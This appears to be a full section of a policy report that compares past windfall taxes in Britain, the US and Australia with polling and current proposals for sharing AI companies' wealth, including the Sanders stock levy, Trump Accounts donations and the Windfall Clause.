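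The 1997 levy fits the compensation theory best. The state had sold the companies too cheaply and regulated them too lightly, so the buyers' gains came partly out of public property. The American tax fits almost as well, because lifting the price controls was a government decision that would move money from drivers to oil companies. In the poll, people disliked that decision and liked the tax that offset it, which is consistent with the theory.

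The Energy Profits Levy is a counterexample, because it has lasted longer than its designers intended even though the British government did not create the producers' advantage. The state had not conscripted anybody either, though one could say that households made a sacrifice while producers profited. The simpler explanation is that the producers were lucky. Their gains came from a war they had nothing to do with, much as the winner's gains in the experiments with two workers came from a lottery, and most people are willing to share that kind of gain.

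The theory predicts Australia's defeat, because the government talked about a fair return and never showed that the state had favoured the miners. It could have said that royalties set in leaner times had let companies take public minerals too cheaply, which is close to what Brown said about the utilities. The theory has a weakness here, because a determined speaker can trace almost any fortune to some favour from the state. Success depends on whether the public already believes the claim. British voters had watched the share sales and pay rises for a decade. An AI levy would need a state favour that voters could name as easily.

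### Whether investors expect another tax

A retroactive tax is economically attractive because people can't change decisions they have already made. Calder cannot undo the investments that led to last year's profit, so a tax on that profit doesn't discourage them. But investors learn from the tax and may expect another. Chennells concludes that a one-off tax on past profits should be efficient, provided people believe it won't be repeated.

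An example shows how much this belief can matter. An investor puts $100 into a start-up that has a one in ten chance of making the stake worth $1,200 and otherwise returns nothing. The average payoff is $120, so the investment is worthwhile. Now suppose the investor thinks there is a one in three chance that the government will take half of any success. The expected loss is 1/10 × 1/3 × $600, or $20. The average payoff falls to $100, and the investor may as well keep the money. If the levy were 10% instead, the average payoff would still be $108 even if the investor were certain of it. The harm therefore depends on the size of the expected levy as well as its likelihood, so a government that takes a large share once has to convince investors that it won't do so again if it wants to avoid deterring investment.

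Some people also object that windfall taxes are unfair because companies should know the tax rules before they decide how to behave, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Investors can hold this view even if they don't fear a second levy.

Taxing a rare windfall with an obvious cause is usually thought to worry investors less, because they can see that the cause won't return. The best example is Britain's 1997 levy on privatised utilities. A government can sell a company only once, so the reason for the tax could not recur. Gordon Brown told Parliament that the levy would not "form a recurring part of the legislative programme", according to Hansard, and Labour did not repeat it in thirteen years in power. In 1981, Margaret Thatcher's government imposed a one-off tax on banks of 2.5% of their non-interest-bearing deposits, which high interest rates had made unusually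 profitable. The tax was not widely seen as a sign that she would tax profits regularly.

The evidence on how investors responded to the 1997 windfall tax is less reassuring. Economics Observatory's *Levies on energy profits* describes the research findings as mainly negative, citing studies that found harm to investor confidence, lower employment and little sign that the utilities' returns had been abnormal. This summary is harsher than Chennells's own abstract, which says the damage depends on whether the promise to levy the tax only once is credible.

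Oil investors have good reason to expect another windfall tax. Prices jump every decade or so, and Britain's temporary levy has risen from 25% to 38% and been extended by more than four years. RSM UK's *UK oil and gas revenues slide as North Sea operators withdraw* (2025) reports that many of the companies leaving the North Sea or selling assets there named the levy as a key reason. These companies want a lower tax and also faced falling prices and an ageing oilfield, so their statements don't show how much the levy contributed. Producers in Norwegian waters face the same total rate as those in Britain, 78%, according to LSE's *Institute responds to potential premature removal of Energy Profits Levy*. However, Norway's rate has been about that high for decades, and its government shares the cost of exploration. The comparison suggests that companies can tolerate a high rate they knew about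 when they invested, and that much of their objection is to frequent changes.

The Smith School's *Implications of the Energy Profits* (2022), a paper from the University of Oxford, argues that fossil fuel prices will probably stay volatile, so governments need long-term policies instead of a series of emergency taxes. Britain's planned charge above a threshold price is such a policy. A company that starts drilling after the law passes will know in advance what it will owe if prices soar, so the tax will not be retroactive for that company. Investors in AI are more like oil drillers than like the utilities of 1997, which had already laid their pipes and cables. Developers are still committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and nobody can say that the boom is over for good.

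### Why three taxes passed and one failed

Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and the three that became law succeeded in different ways. The American tax was popular but raised only a fifth of what its supporters had promised. The 1997 levy raised the planned sum and then ended, while the British oil levy is still in force.

Australia's mining tax failed even though the country's minerals were publicly owned, like Alaska's oil. The difference may be that Australia tried to change its terms halfway through a boom. The miners had paid the royalties the states asked for, and could say they had kept their side of the deal.

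The taxes the public accepted all had a cause that people could name in a few words: a cheap sale, the end of price controls, a war. Australians could also name the cause of their boom, but many credited mining with keeping the country out of recession after the 2008 financial crisis. The industry therefore had a good reputation to defend, whereas British utility bosses and American oil companies had mostly lost theirs.

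Mining companies in Australia could also credibly threaten to delay new projects, and a voter in Queensland could picture the lost jobs. The British utilities were legally bound to supply their customers and could not move their water mains elsewhere. A threat to delay projects doesn't have to be true to work. Rio Tinto, another big miner, denied reports that it had shelved an A$11 billion expansion because of the tax.

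Preparation probably mattered too, though the record is mixed. Labour defended its levy for more than four years before collecting anything, and fought an election on it. An Australian parliamentary committee report criticised Rudd's government for announcing its tax without any meaningful dialogue with the industry or the states. The consultation panel delivered its first interim report around the start of June, weeks after the advertisements began. But the Energy Profits Levy came in with almost no notice, under a government that had recently opposed it, so a crisis can evidently substitute for a long campaign.

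The last difference is what people expected to get. British voters could connect the levy to jobs for unemployed teenagers in 1997 and to their heating bills in 2022. Carter suggested spending the American revenue on public transport, alternative energy and relief for poor families (Tax Notes (2005)). The Australian plan would have paid for a lower company tax rate, larger retirement savings and new infrastructure. These benefits were substantial, but most would have arrived years later, and few voters would have noticed that a tax on iron ore had paid for them.

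## What polls say people want from AI wealth, and how firm the support is

No government has yet fought an election over a levy on AI companies, so nobody knows whether voters would accept one, as British voters accepted a windfall tax on privatised utilities in 1997, or turn against it, as many Australians did with a proposed mining tax in 2010. For now the direct evidence comes from polls, which record opinions about an idea that most respondents have only recently heard of.

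Four surveys deal with sharing AI wealth. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives results from Verasight, a commercial polling firm, on Sanders's plan to move half the companies' stock. *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* comes from Just Capital, a non-profit that polls Americans about how companies should behave. *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a worldwide survey that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with the Windfall Trust, which works on ways to share the gains from AI. The largest survey is in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which helps develop policies for spreading those gains. Both CSAIP and the Windfall Trust presumably want sharing to be popular, though CSAIP also published its results for the policies that did badly.

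| | Who answered | When | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults | 18–19 June 2026 | Moving half of AI companies' stock to a publicly owned fund | 69% support, or 64% when the question named Sanders |
| Just Capital | Americans, number not given | July 2026 | Whether everyone should get a direct financial benefit from AI companies' wealth | 65% yes |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,041 people in 64 countries, not representative | Not given | A future of guaranteed jobs or one of guaranteed income | 52% jobs, 39% income |
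| CSAIP | 56,000 Americans | Published 28 August 2026 | 79 economic policies, after arguments for and against | 61 had more supporters than opponents |

Just Capital's figure is the hardest to assess because its newsletter doesn't give the sample size or the exact question. It reports agreement from 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. In most groups the favourite method was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest respondents preferred public ownership stakes, share transfers, and spending on retraining and AI safety.

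### Half the stock, with and without Sanders's name

Verasight told people that a senator had recently proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and asked whether they supported this. It randomly chose about half the respondents to read Bernie Sanders's name, while the others read only "a Senator". The comparison therefore measures a *party cue*, the effect that a politician's or party's name has on people's view of a policy. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives the full answers:

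| | "A Senator" (849 people) | Sanders named (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

With Sanders's name attached, the plan seems to have lost lukewarm supporters and gained a few people at both extremes. The overall drop of five points could be chance, though, because Verasight's margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample implies about four points for each half and between five and six for the difference between them.

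Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%. Because this group is small, the margin on that comparison is probably between eight and ten points, depending on how many Republicans took part, so the drop is likely to be real but may be much smaller or larger than 11 points. Support among adults under 30 also fell, from 81% to 69%, though few people would have predicted that Sanders's name would lower support among young people.

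Even so, nearly half of Republicans supported a plan with a left-wing senator's name on it. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that on 5 June President Trump said a public stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" and would make Americans rich. Industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. Verasight didn't test Trump's name, which might win over more Republicans but lose Democrats. In Canada, party loyalty shaped people's views of the carbon charge far more than the rebates did.

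According to the investment platform Webull, Sanders later wrote that 69% of Americans supported "my bill". Support was 69% among people who didn't see his name and 64% among those who did. Neither group was judging the bill itself, because the question left out the yearly payments and the commission that would vote the public's shares. Mentioning the payments might have made the plan more popular.

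Verasight interviewed people on 18 and 19 June, according to its full results, though its summary gives 29 June as the last day. Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June, so few respondents can have heard a developed argument on either side. Half had never heard of Anthropic's Claude and probably knew little about the company whose stock they were being asked to divide.

### Help for workers comes first

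CSAIP's 79 policies fall into four groups: taxes and revenue, income support, the labour market and training, and ownership and governance. After people read the arguments, labour-market policies had significantly more support than any other group. Retraining, apprenticeships and compensation for workers displaced by AI were all popular. CSAIP notes that tax and ownership policies use the least familiar mechanisms, which may explain part of the gap.

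Another explanation is that a training scheme sounds like a benefit, while a tax sounds like a cost. A poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, partly tests this because it attached the same tax on AI companies to every use of the money. Support was 74% for both training displaced workers and a job-creation programme, 70% for longer or larger unemployment insurance, and 59% for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Since the tax didn't change, the 15-point range must come from what people thought of the spending.

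Fear of losing work probably explains this. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. Fortune (2026), reporting on a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris, concludes that workers want help getting through the change rather than "a check to sit it out". In that poll, 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers.

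People also seem to value work for more than the pay. The Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents to choose between two futures in which AI does most tasks. In one, everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central to life. People who chose jobs wrote about identity, purpose and companionship. However, the shorter hours and better conditions made these jobs more attractive than most real ones, and only 26.6% of respondents said their current job was good by their own definition. The result was closer in North America, where 47.2% chose jobs and 40.8% chose income.

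A much larger American survey had a similar result. The firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 people to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work, and Ramamurti reports their answers in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. They preferred a government guarantee of jobs to a basic income, although people who had voted Democratic in both 2020 and 2024 leaned more towards a basic income. Blue Rose also ran CSAIP's survey, so the two aren't fully independent.

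When the same 12,000 people were asked who should own the robots and AI systems, the most common answer was an equal share for every citizen. Even more wanted the public to share in AI companies' profits. Trump voters also preferred broad sharing to private ownership. But the question described a world where almost nobody earns a wage, so owning part of the machines would be one of the few ways left to make a living. The answers are weaker evidence of how people would view a levy on companies in 2026, when most adults still have jobs.

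Americans support sharing AI's gains but put other things first. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a survey of what Americans want from AI policy, found that statements about equal access and public investment came at the bottom of every ranking. Fathom describes the support for equal access as "wide but shallow". Yet people preferred giving workers active support to letting the market adapt by 59% to 32%, and every workforce policy in the survey won a majority, including public wealth funds.

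### Public services at home, cash from a global fund

Two answers in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey look contradictory. Asked what they would want for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services, such as healthcare, education, transport and housing, while cash came last at 10%. But asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services.

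At least 24% of respondents must have chosen both services for their community and cash from the fund, since 57% chose the first and 67% chose the second. At least 48% wanted services but did not choose to have the fund provide them, since no more than 9% chose that way of delivering the money.

The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to deliver them. In its sample, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right and 27% trusted it. When asked what worried them about an AI wealth fund, 48.7% named corruption in handing out the money, the most common answer, and 32.2% named government interference. On this reading, people can want a good free clinic and still ask for cash, because they expect money for the clinic to be lost to corruption.

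Distrust is a good explanation, but the questions also differed in other ways. "Free public services" implies that the services exist and work. A global fund is distant, so sending money to people's phones may seem the only practical thing for it to do. One option combined "government grants" with "better public services", so anyone who disliked grants to governments had to reject the services too. The explanation would be stronger if the people who distrusted their governments were the ones who chose cash from the fund, but the group's account of the survey doesn't include that breakdown.

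Respondents' views on who should run the fund also fit with distrust, as hardly anyone wanted ministers in charge. They preferred a small team of experts at the start (52%) and a large representative council once the fund operated worldwide (69%). Asked how to choose the council's members, 48% favoured expertise, 34% elections and 11% appointment by governments.

Respondents also wanted to spend the money unequally. If the budget was limited, 55% would give larger amounts to fewer people in real need, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI hadn't caused the poverty there. This doesn't fit well with the reason respondents chose most often for sharing AI wealth, that AI is built on shared human knowledge, which suggests equal shares. Job losses were the most common reason in Europe, by a narrow margin, and in the Middle East and North Africa, by a wide one. That reason fits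 better with payments according to need.

The participants all had reliable internet access and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two-thirds were under 35, and 98% came across AI at least weekly. They trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, but a sample with more pensioners and fewer AI users might well reverse that result.

Americans may distrust the government less where AI is concerned, or at least divide their distrust between the government and AI companies. In Verasight's survey, 49% said the government should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 15% said the companies should. But people who want the government to oversee AI safety may not want it to manage a trillion dollars. Only 9% thought the companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly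 meant to benefit the companies. People would probably be suspicious of voluntary gifts from the companies too. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI polling, found low to middling trust in technology companies, and often no high trust in governments either.

Verasight asked about a fund "owned by the American public". This wording doesn't mention the federal government, although the shares in Sanders's bill would go to the Treasury. People who object to the government taking property might answer differently if they were told who would hold the shares.

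### How firm the answers are

Some people tend to say yes to whatever they are asked, especially when they have no strong opinion. This *agreement bias* inflates support for any policy that a survey presents on its own. All four surveys found majorities in favour of something, and agreement bias could account for several percentage points of that support in each.

In another Verasight poll, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults surveyed from 3 to 8 June chose from a list the measures they wanted policymakers to adopt. The most popular, at 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend. Free retraining came next at 37.3%, and 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. The more drastic stock levy won 69% approval when people were asked about it on its own. The plans differ, and people may leave an item on a list unticked without opposing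 it, but the gap still shows how much a headline figure depends on the way the pollster asks.

The stock question also didn't let people say they were unsure. Other questions in the same survey did, and between 33% and 56% of respondents said so. If a third had done so on the stock question, drawn in proportion from supporters and opponents, support would have been 46% and opposition 21%. More of the unsure would probably have come from the 68% who chose "somewhat support" or "somewhat oppose", leaving the 21% who strongly supported the plan and the 12% who strongly opposed it as the people with firm views.

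CSAIP's method deals with part of this problem. Respondents read a very short argument for each policy and one against, and then had to choose a side. Because nobody could remain undecided, net support converts directly into the share of supporters:

share in favour = (100 + net support) ÷ 2

| Net support after argument | Number of policies | Supporters in every 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| +40 points or more | 12 | 70 or more |
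| +15 to +40 | 36 | 57.5 to 70 |
| 0 to +15 | 13 | 50 to 57.5 |
| Negative | 18 | Fewer than 50 |

A 15-point lead is less secure than it looks, because it would disappear if 7.5 of every 100 people switched sides. For the top 12 policies, 20 of every 100 would have to switch.

Mentioning AI doesn't seem to have increased support. CSAIP reports that 31 of the 48 policies that directly mention AI had majority support. If CSAIP counts majorities the same way throughout, 30 of the other 31 policies did too. Those other policies included familiar ones that CSAIP added for comparison, so people may just have preferred what they knew. Either way, people can support better unemployment benefits without hearing about AI, and opponents of a new tax can attack the AI part as untested.

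The arguments in CSAIP's survey were only about a sentence long, whereas Australia's mining companies advertised for 53 days. CSAIP says this kind of test ranks policies against one another and can't show which message would win a campaign. No respondent heard that their pension fund held the shares, or that the company might move its staff abroad.

In Verasight's survey, 27% said AI companies did more good than harm and 37% said the opposite. Oil and gas companies were rated about as badly (25% and 40%), and banks much better (38% and 20%). Like AI companies now, British utilities and American oil companies were unpopular when governments taxed their windfalls. But hostility to AI companies may be shallow, since 63% of Verasight's respondents said the companies had made no difference to their own finances.

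### When voters decide on taxing great wealth

The best test of support is a vote that has consequences and follows a campaign. No such vote has yet been specifically about AI wealth, but two recent votes were about the wealth of the very rich.

On 30 November 2025 the Swiss voted on a proposal by the Young Socialists, the youth wing of the Social Democratic Party, to fund climate policy with a 50% tax on the part of any inheritance or gift above 50 million francs. About 78% voted no, and the proposal lost in every canton. Only a few thousand households were rich enough to be affected, so almost everyone who voted no would never have paid the tax. The government warned that rich residents would leave and that the country would lose the taxes they already paid. Owners of family companies said their heirs would have to sell the business to pay the bill, a problem that a levy paid in new shares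 would avoid. The vote shows that a 50% tax can fail badly even when it applies only to the very rich. It isn't evidence that polls overstate support, because polls had already pointed to a clear defeat.

California came much closer with Proposition 40, which would have charged billionaires a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth, with 90% of the revenue going to healthcare. In October, a University of California, Berkeley poll found 45% of registered voters in favour, 43% against and 12% undecided, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). In November, with counting almost over, 52.9% had voted no and 47.1% yes. If everyone voted and those with an opinion in October kept it, about five in six of the undecided voted no.

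Opponents of the tax outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and their main committee raised more than $333 million, over $100 million of it from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Democrats also received conflicting cues, because Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, opposed the tax while Sanders campaigned for it. It is impossible to say which of these changed people's minds, or whether unsure voters just preferred to leave things as they were.

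The arguments over California's billionaire tax would come up again over an AI levy. Newsom said that billionaires would leave. To stop them from escaping the tax, the measure applied to those resident on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, and the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge over that date. Opponents also said that legislators could change the measure with a two-thirds vote and might extend the tax to other people, a claim that fact-checkers examined in the coverage collected in Lookout's *Election 2026*. Voters who wanted better hospitals could not be sure that the tax would pay for them, because estimates of its revenue ran from about $30 billion, in a Hoover Institution paper, to about $100 billion, in a paper that one of the measure's drafters co-wrote. The Hoover paper concluded that the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off after billionaires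 left.

Brin and Larry Page, Google's other founder, had already begun moving out of California before the tax's cut-off date. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised to stay for eight years in return for non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company. Leaving the country is harder than leaving a state, and Newsom himself wanted a federal minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, so California's result is weaker evidence about a national tax than about a state one.

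Voters also approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on personal property such as business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. It was ahead by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted, as quoted in Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). Billionaires gave $159 million to the campaign (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections for their wealth*, 2026), but its advertisements and leaflets were about protecting pensions and retirement accounts. Firefighters' and police unions backed it. Many supporters may have been thinking of their own savings, so the result doesn't prove that Californians think billionaires' wealth should be safe from tax.

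Americans sometimes vote for higher taxes on the rich. In November 2022 Massachusetts narrowly approved an extra tax on incomes above $1 million for schools and transport, while California rejected one on incomes above $2 million to pay for electric cars. Ronayne (2022), in *Environmental groups wanted to hit California’s wealthy with an extra tax*, called the California result a win for Newsom, who had campaigned against the tax. In 2024, voters in Washington state decided by nearly two to one to keep a tax on large capital gains that their legislature had passed in 2021. These taxes applied to income or to profits from selling assets, and Washington's was already in force, which may have made it feel normal.

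The 5.2 million Californians who voted for Proposition 40 had heard the case against it for months, so their votes are better evidence of firm support than any poll. But they voted for a tax of 5% on a billionaire's wealth, while Sanders's levy would take half of a company. The healthcare union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, but because of Proposition 42 it will also have to persuade voters to amend the state constitution. Proposition 42 doesn't bind Congress, so it wouldn't block a federal levy like Sanders's.

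## The main AI proposals set against the evidence

The plans for sharing AI wealth are mostly much vaguer than the measure Californians voted on. They range from a 38-page Senate bill to remarks that President Trump made to reporters, so two people who both want the public to have "a stake in AI" may have very different transfers in mind. Congress had enacted none of these plans by early December 2026. The closest to a working scheme is Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, has pledged stock to it.

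### What the Sanders bill would do

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would reach far beyond the largest AI companies, which Sanders says are his target. It covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, AI services or advanced robotics. The U.S. Senate text defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would owe the tax, but so would Nvidia and a maker of warehouse robots with a few hundred million dollars in sales.

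The fund would receive the same mix of shares as existing holders have, so founders whose special shares carry extra votes would have to give up half of those votes too. To leave the Treasury with a fraction *s* of the company, a firm with *N* shares must issue

new shares = N × s ÷ (1 − s)

At a rate of 50%, a firm with 100 shares issues another 100, so the new shares make up half the total. If the firm underpays, the penalty is calculated as if the rate were 60%, or 150 new shares. Some in the industry have had in mind a voluntary stake of 5%, for which the firm would issue about five shares.

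Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would apply it again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares it pays to staff. Unlike a tax on past gains, that would make new investment much less attractive. For example, a company might be worth $100 billion, with the fund and private shareholders owning $50 billion each. If it sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre, it must give the fund the same number free. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion, the new investors $10 billion and the earlier private shareholders only $45 billion. Those earlier shareholders break even only if the data centre turns out to be worth $20 billion, twice what it cost. Companies could avoid some of this cost by borrowing instead, but that would make them more fragile.

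A commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and fill as many board seats as the stake allowed. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Members couldn't own AI shares or work for an AI company within five years of leaving, and the commission would publish its votes every three months. These rules offer serious protection against personal corruption but weaker protection against party control, because one party may hold the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Its leaders would have to consult a senior member of the other party on five of the seven lists, but they wouldn't have to follow that member's advice.

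The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Earning a good return isn't among them, although the payments to citizens depend on company profits. The fund's board members could put these goals ahead of other shareholders' financial interests, and nobody could successfully sue them for it.

Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them within 90 days, and the levy would fall only on the AI part. Google, for example, would have to separate its AI models from its search advertising. The two halves could not share directors or lend to each other, and an AI company could not form a joint venture with a company in another industry, such as a drug maker. Ninety days is very short for this, given that AT&T had two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s.

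The bill also addresses the critics' prediction that companies would move offshore. It would treat a company that moved its legal home abroad as American if its former shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a substantial part of its business stayed in the United States. The rule exempts companies with substantial operations in the new country, and it would not cover a new company founded abroad, such as in London.

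The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. As of mid-August, the Senate record listed no other sponsor. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and he will have to introduce it again.

### How the $1,000 adds up

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's share prices. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. That is up to $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 342 million people. Congress would have to approve the spending every year, as Alaska's legislators do with their dividend. It could also spend the money on health care, education or housing, but paying everybody $1,000 would leave almost nothing for them.

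It is unclear where $350 billion in cash would come from. The bill bars any payout that requires selling the fund's shares. Sanders told reporters the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a given class, so the fund could get its $350 billion only if private shareholders got $350 billion too. That $700 billion is about 2.7 times what Nvidia would earn in a year at the pace of its latest quarter.

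| Dividends as a share of company value | Fund's yearly income | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $350 billion | About $1,020 |
| 2% | $140 billion | About $410 |
| 0.5% | $35 billion | About $100 |

Large technology companies often pay small dividends and spend more on buying back their own shares, which pays only the shareholders who sell. The fund would get no cash from a buyback, but it would gain control. If the fund held 100 of a company's 200 shares and the company bought back 20 from private owners, the fund would hold 100 of the remaining 180, or 56%.

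A first payment closer to $100 than $1,000 could damage the scheme's standing more than a modest promise would have, judging by how Alaskans reacted when payments fell short of what they expected. Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money it had paid in, but the fund would bear half of any fall in value, and the yearly payment would shrink as a result.

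### Stakes that companies agree to

Many people in the industry support a public fund in principle. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested one that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Anthropic has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Endorsing a fund does not commit a company to any particular payment until someone sets a percentage.

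Altman named a figure, 5% of profits, which Sanders dismissed. At that rate, AI companies would need combined profits of about $6.8 trillion a year to pay every American $1,000. Nvidia, whose profits are far larger than those of the AI developers, would contribute about $13 billion a year, or $38 per person, and a developer with no profit would contribute nothing. Sanders also told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Even a larger share of profits would not provide that, because it carries no votes.

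President Trump prefers stakes that companies agree to. He said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner, and that he would soon meet AI companies about it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is about $175 per American if the government sold the stake and shared out the money, or about $9 a year if it kept the stake and paid out 5% of its value.

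Fortune (2026) cites a report that Trump's officials disagree about what to do with any government equity in AI firms, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring a wealth fund and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferring to put the equity into Trump Accounts. Trump ordered officials in 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but none existed by June 2026, according to The Center Square. The administration had released no details of any AI stakes by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

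The US government already has experience owning company shares. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, counts about 30 announced deals. The biggest gave the government 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 in return for grant money that Congress had already provided. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in British AI start-ups. Governments paid for these stakes, so owners cannot call them confiscation, but buying 2% of a $3 trillion company would cost taxpayers $60 billion.

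### Gifts to children's accounts

Trump Accounts, which opened on 4 July 2026, are investment accounts for American children under 18. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028. Anyone can add money, and by 1 December the total was above $9 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). The computer maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan have pledged $6.25 billion.

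SpaceX is the most important donor from the AI boom so far. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, pledged $320 million in stock in July, weeks after the company went public at a value of $1.77 trillion (The Next Web, *SpaceX's Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts*). In late November, Musk promised two shares for every child in America, worth $18 billion in all (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*), or about $250 per child. The shares will go only to active Trump Accounts, so a child whose parents never open one will get nothing (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*).

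Bessent said on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, that one of the company's founders also plans a large gift, but he did not identify the donor or the amount (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026). Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, predicted in July that private commitments would exceed $100 billion within a year (Bennett, *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*, 2026). The pledges from Musk, the Dells and Shotwell come to about $25 billion.

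These gifts are not entirely voluntary. Like the Sanders bill, SpaceX's gift would reduce the value of other shareholders' stock without their permission. Lin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* that SpaceX will issue new shares for its half of the gift, while Musk will give the other half from his own holding after June 2027, when he may first sell or transfer it. The company's half therefore works like a small stock levy. At its listing price SpaceX had about 13 billion shares, so issuing one for each of the country's 73 million children dilutes the other owners by a little over half of one percent. Somebody with $10,000 of SpaceX stock would lose about $55, compared with $5,000 under the Sanders bill.

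A compulsory levy at least applies the same rule to every company above the threshold. A company that voluntarily gives away 5% of itself has less to offer new investors than a rival that gives nothing. Donors can also change their minds. However, Musk's pledge needs no vote in Congress and will probably survive any lawsuit, while the Sanders bill has produced no money and may never do so.

### Taxes on profits, sales and capital gains

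Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a June essay that taxes could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Roll Call quotes the essay's two sources of revenue, "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax", and mentions capital accounts for every citizen as another possibility. According to the Congressional Research Service, there was no evidence in July 2026 that AI had caused widespread disruption to jobs, so Amodei's condition had not been met.

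A tax on company profits would have raised nothing from Anthropic's operations in the third quarter of 2026 and a great deal from Nvidia's. A capital gains tax, by contrast, falls on people who sell shares for more than they paid, so it would reach an early investor who sells even if the company never makes a profit. It could also charge a founder with billions at a higher rate than an employee with a few thousand shares, which a stock levy can't do. But owners can postpone the tax for decades by keeping their shares and borrowing against them, and under American law heirs owe nothing on gains made before they inherit. The tax would also fall on people whose gains had nothing to do with AI.

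Governments could instead tax sales, or each word a model produces, as the essay on Bruce Schneier's website proposed. A 3% tax on Anthropic's latest sales would raise about $2 billion a year despite the company's operating loss. But the company would owe the tax whether or not it had a windfall, as with the American oil tax of the 1980s, and customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

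Two billion dollars is about $6 for every American. The same money could fund *wage insurance*, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. If a paralegal's pay falls from $60,000 a year to $45,000 and the insurance covers half the loss, the payment is $7,500. At that rate, $2 billion would cover about 270,000 people. A small tax can therefore provide a noticeable benefit only if relatively few people receive it.

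### Promises made before the gains

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise, before they have any serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate a large part of such profits for the benefit of humanity. The expected cost is low when a company makes the promise, because such profits are unlikely, and investors would have years to learn about the promise before the company had to pay.

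For example, a company might promise to donate a fifth of any profit above 1% of the world's economic output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. The threshold would then be $1.2 trillion. Nvidia's profit, at its latest quarter's pace, is about $260 billion a year, and would have to grow more than fourfold before the company owed anything. A threshold this high makes the promise easy to sign, but it also means the public might wait a long time for any money.

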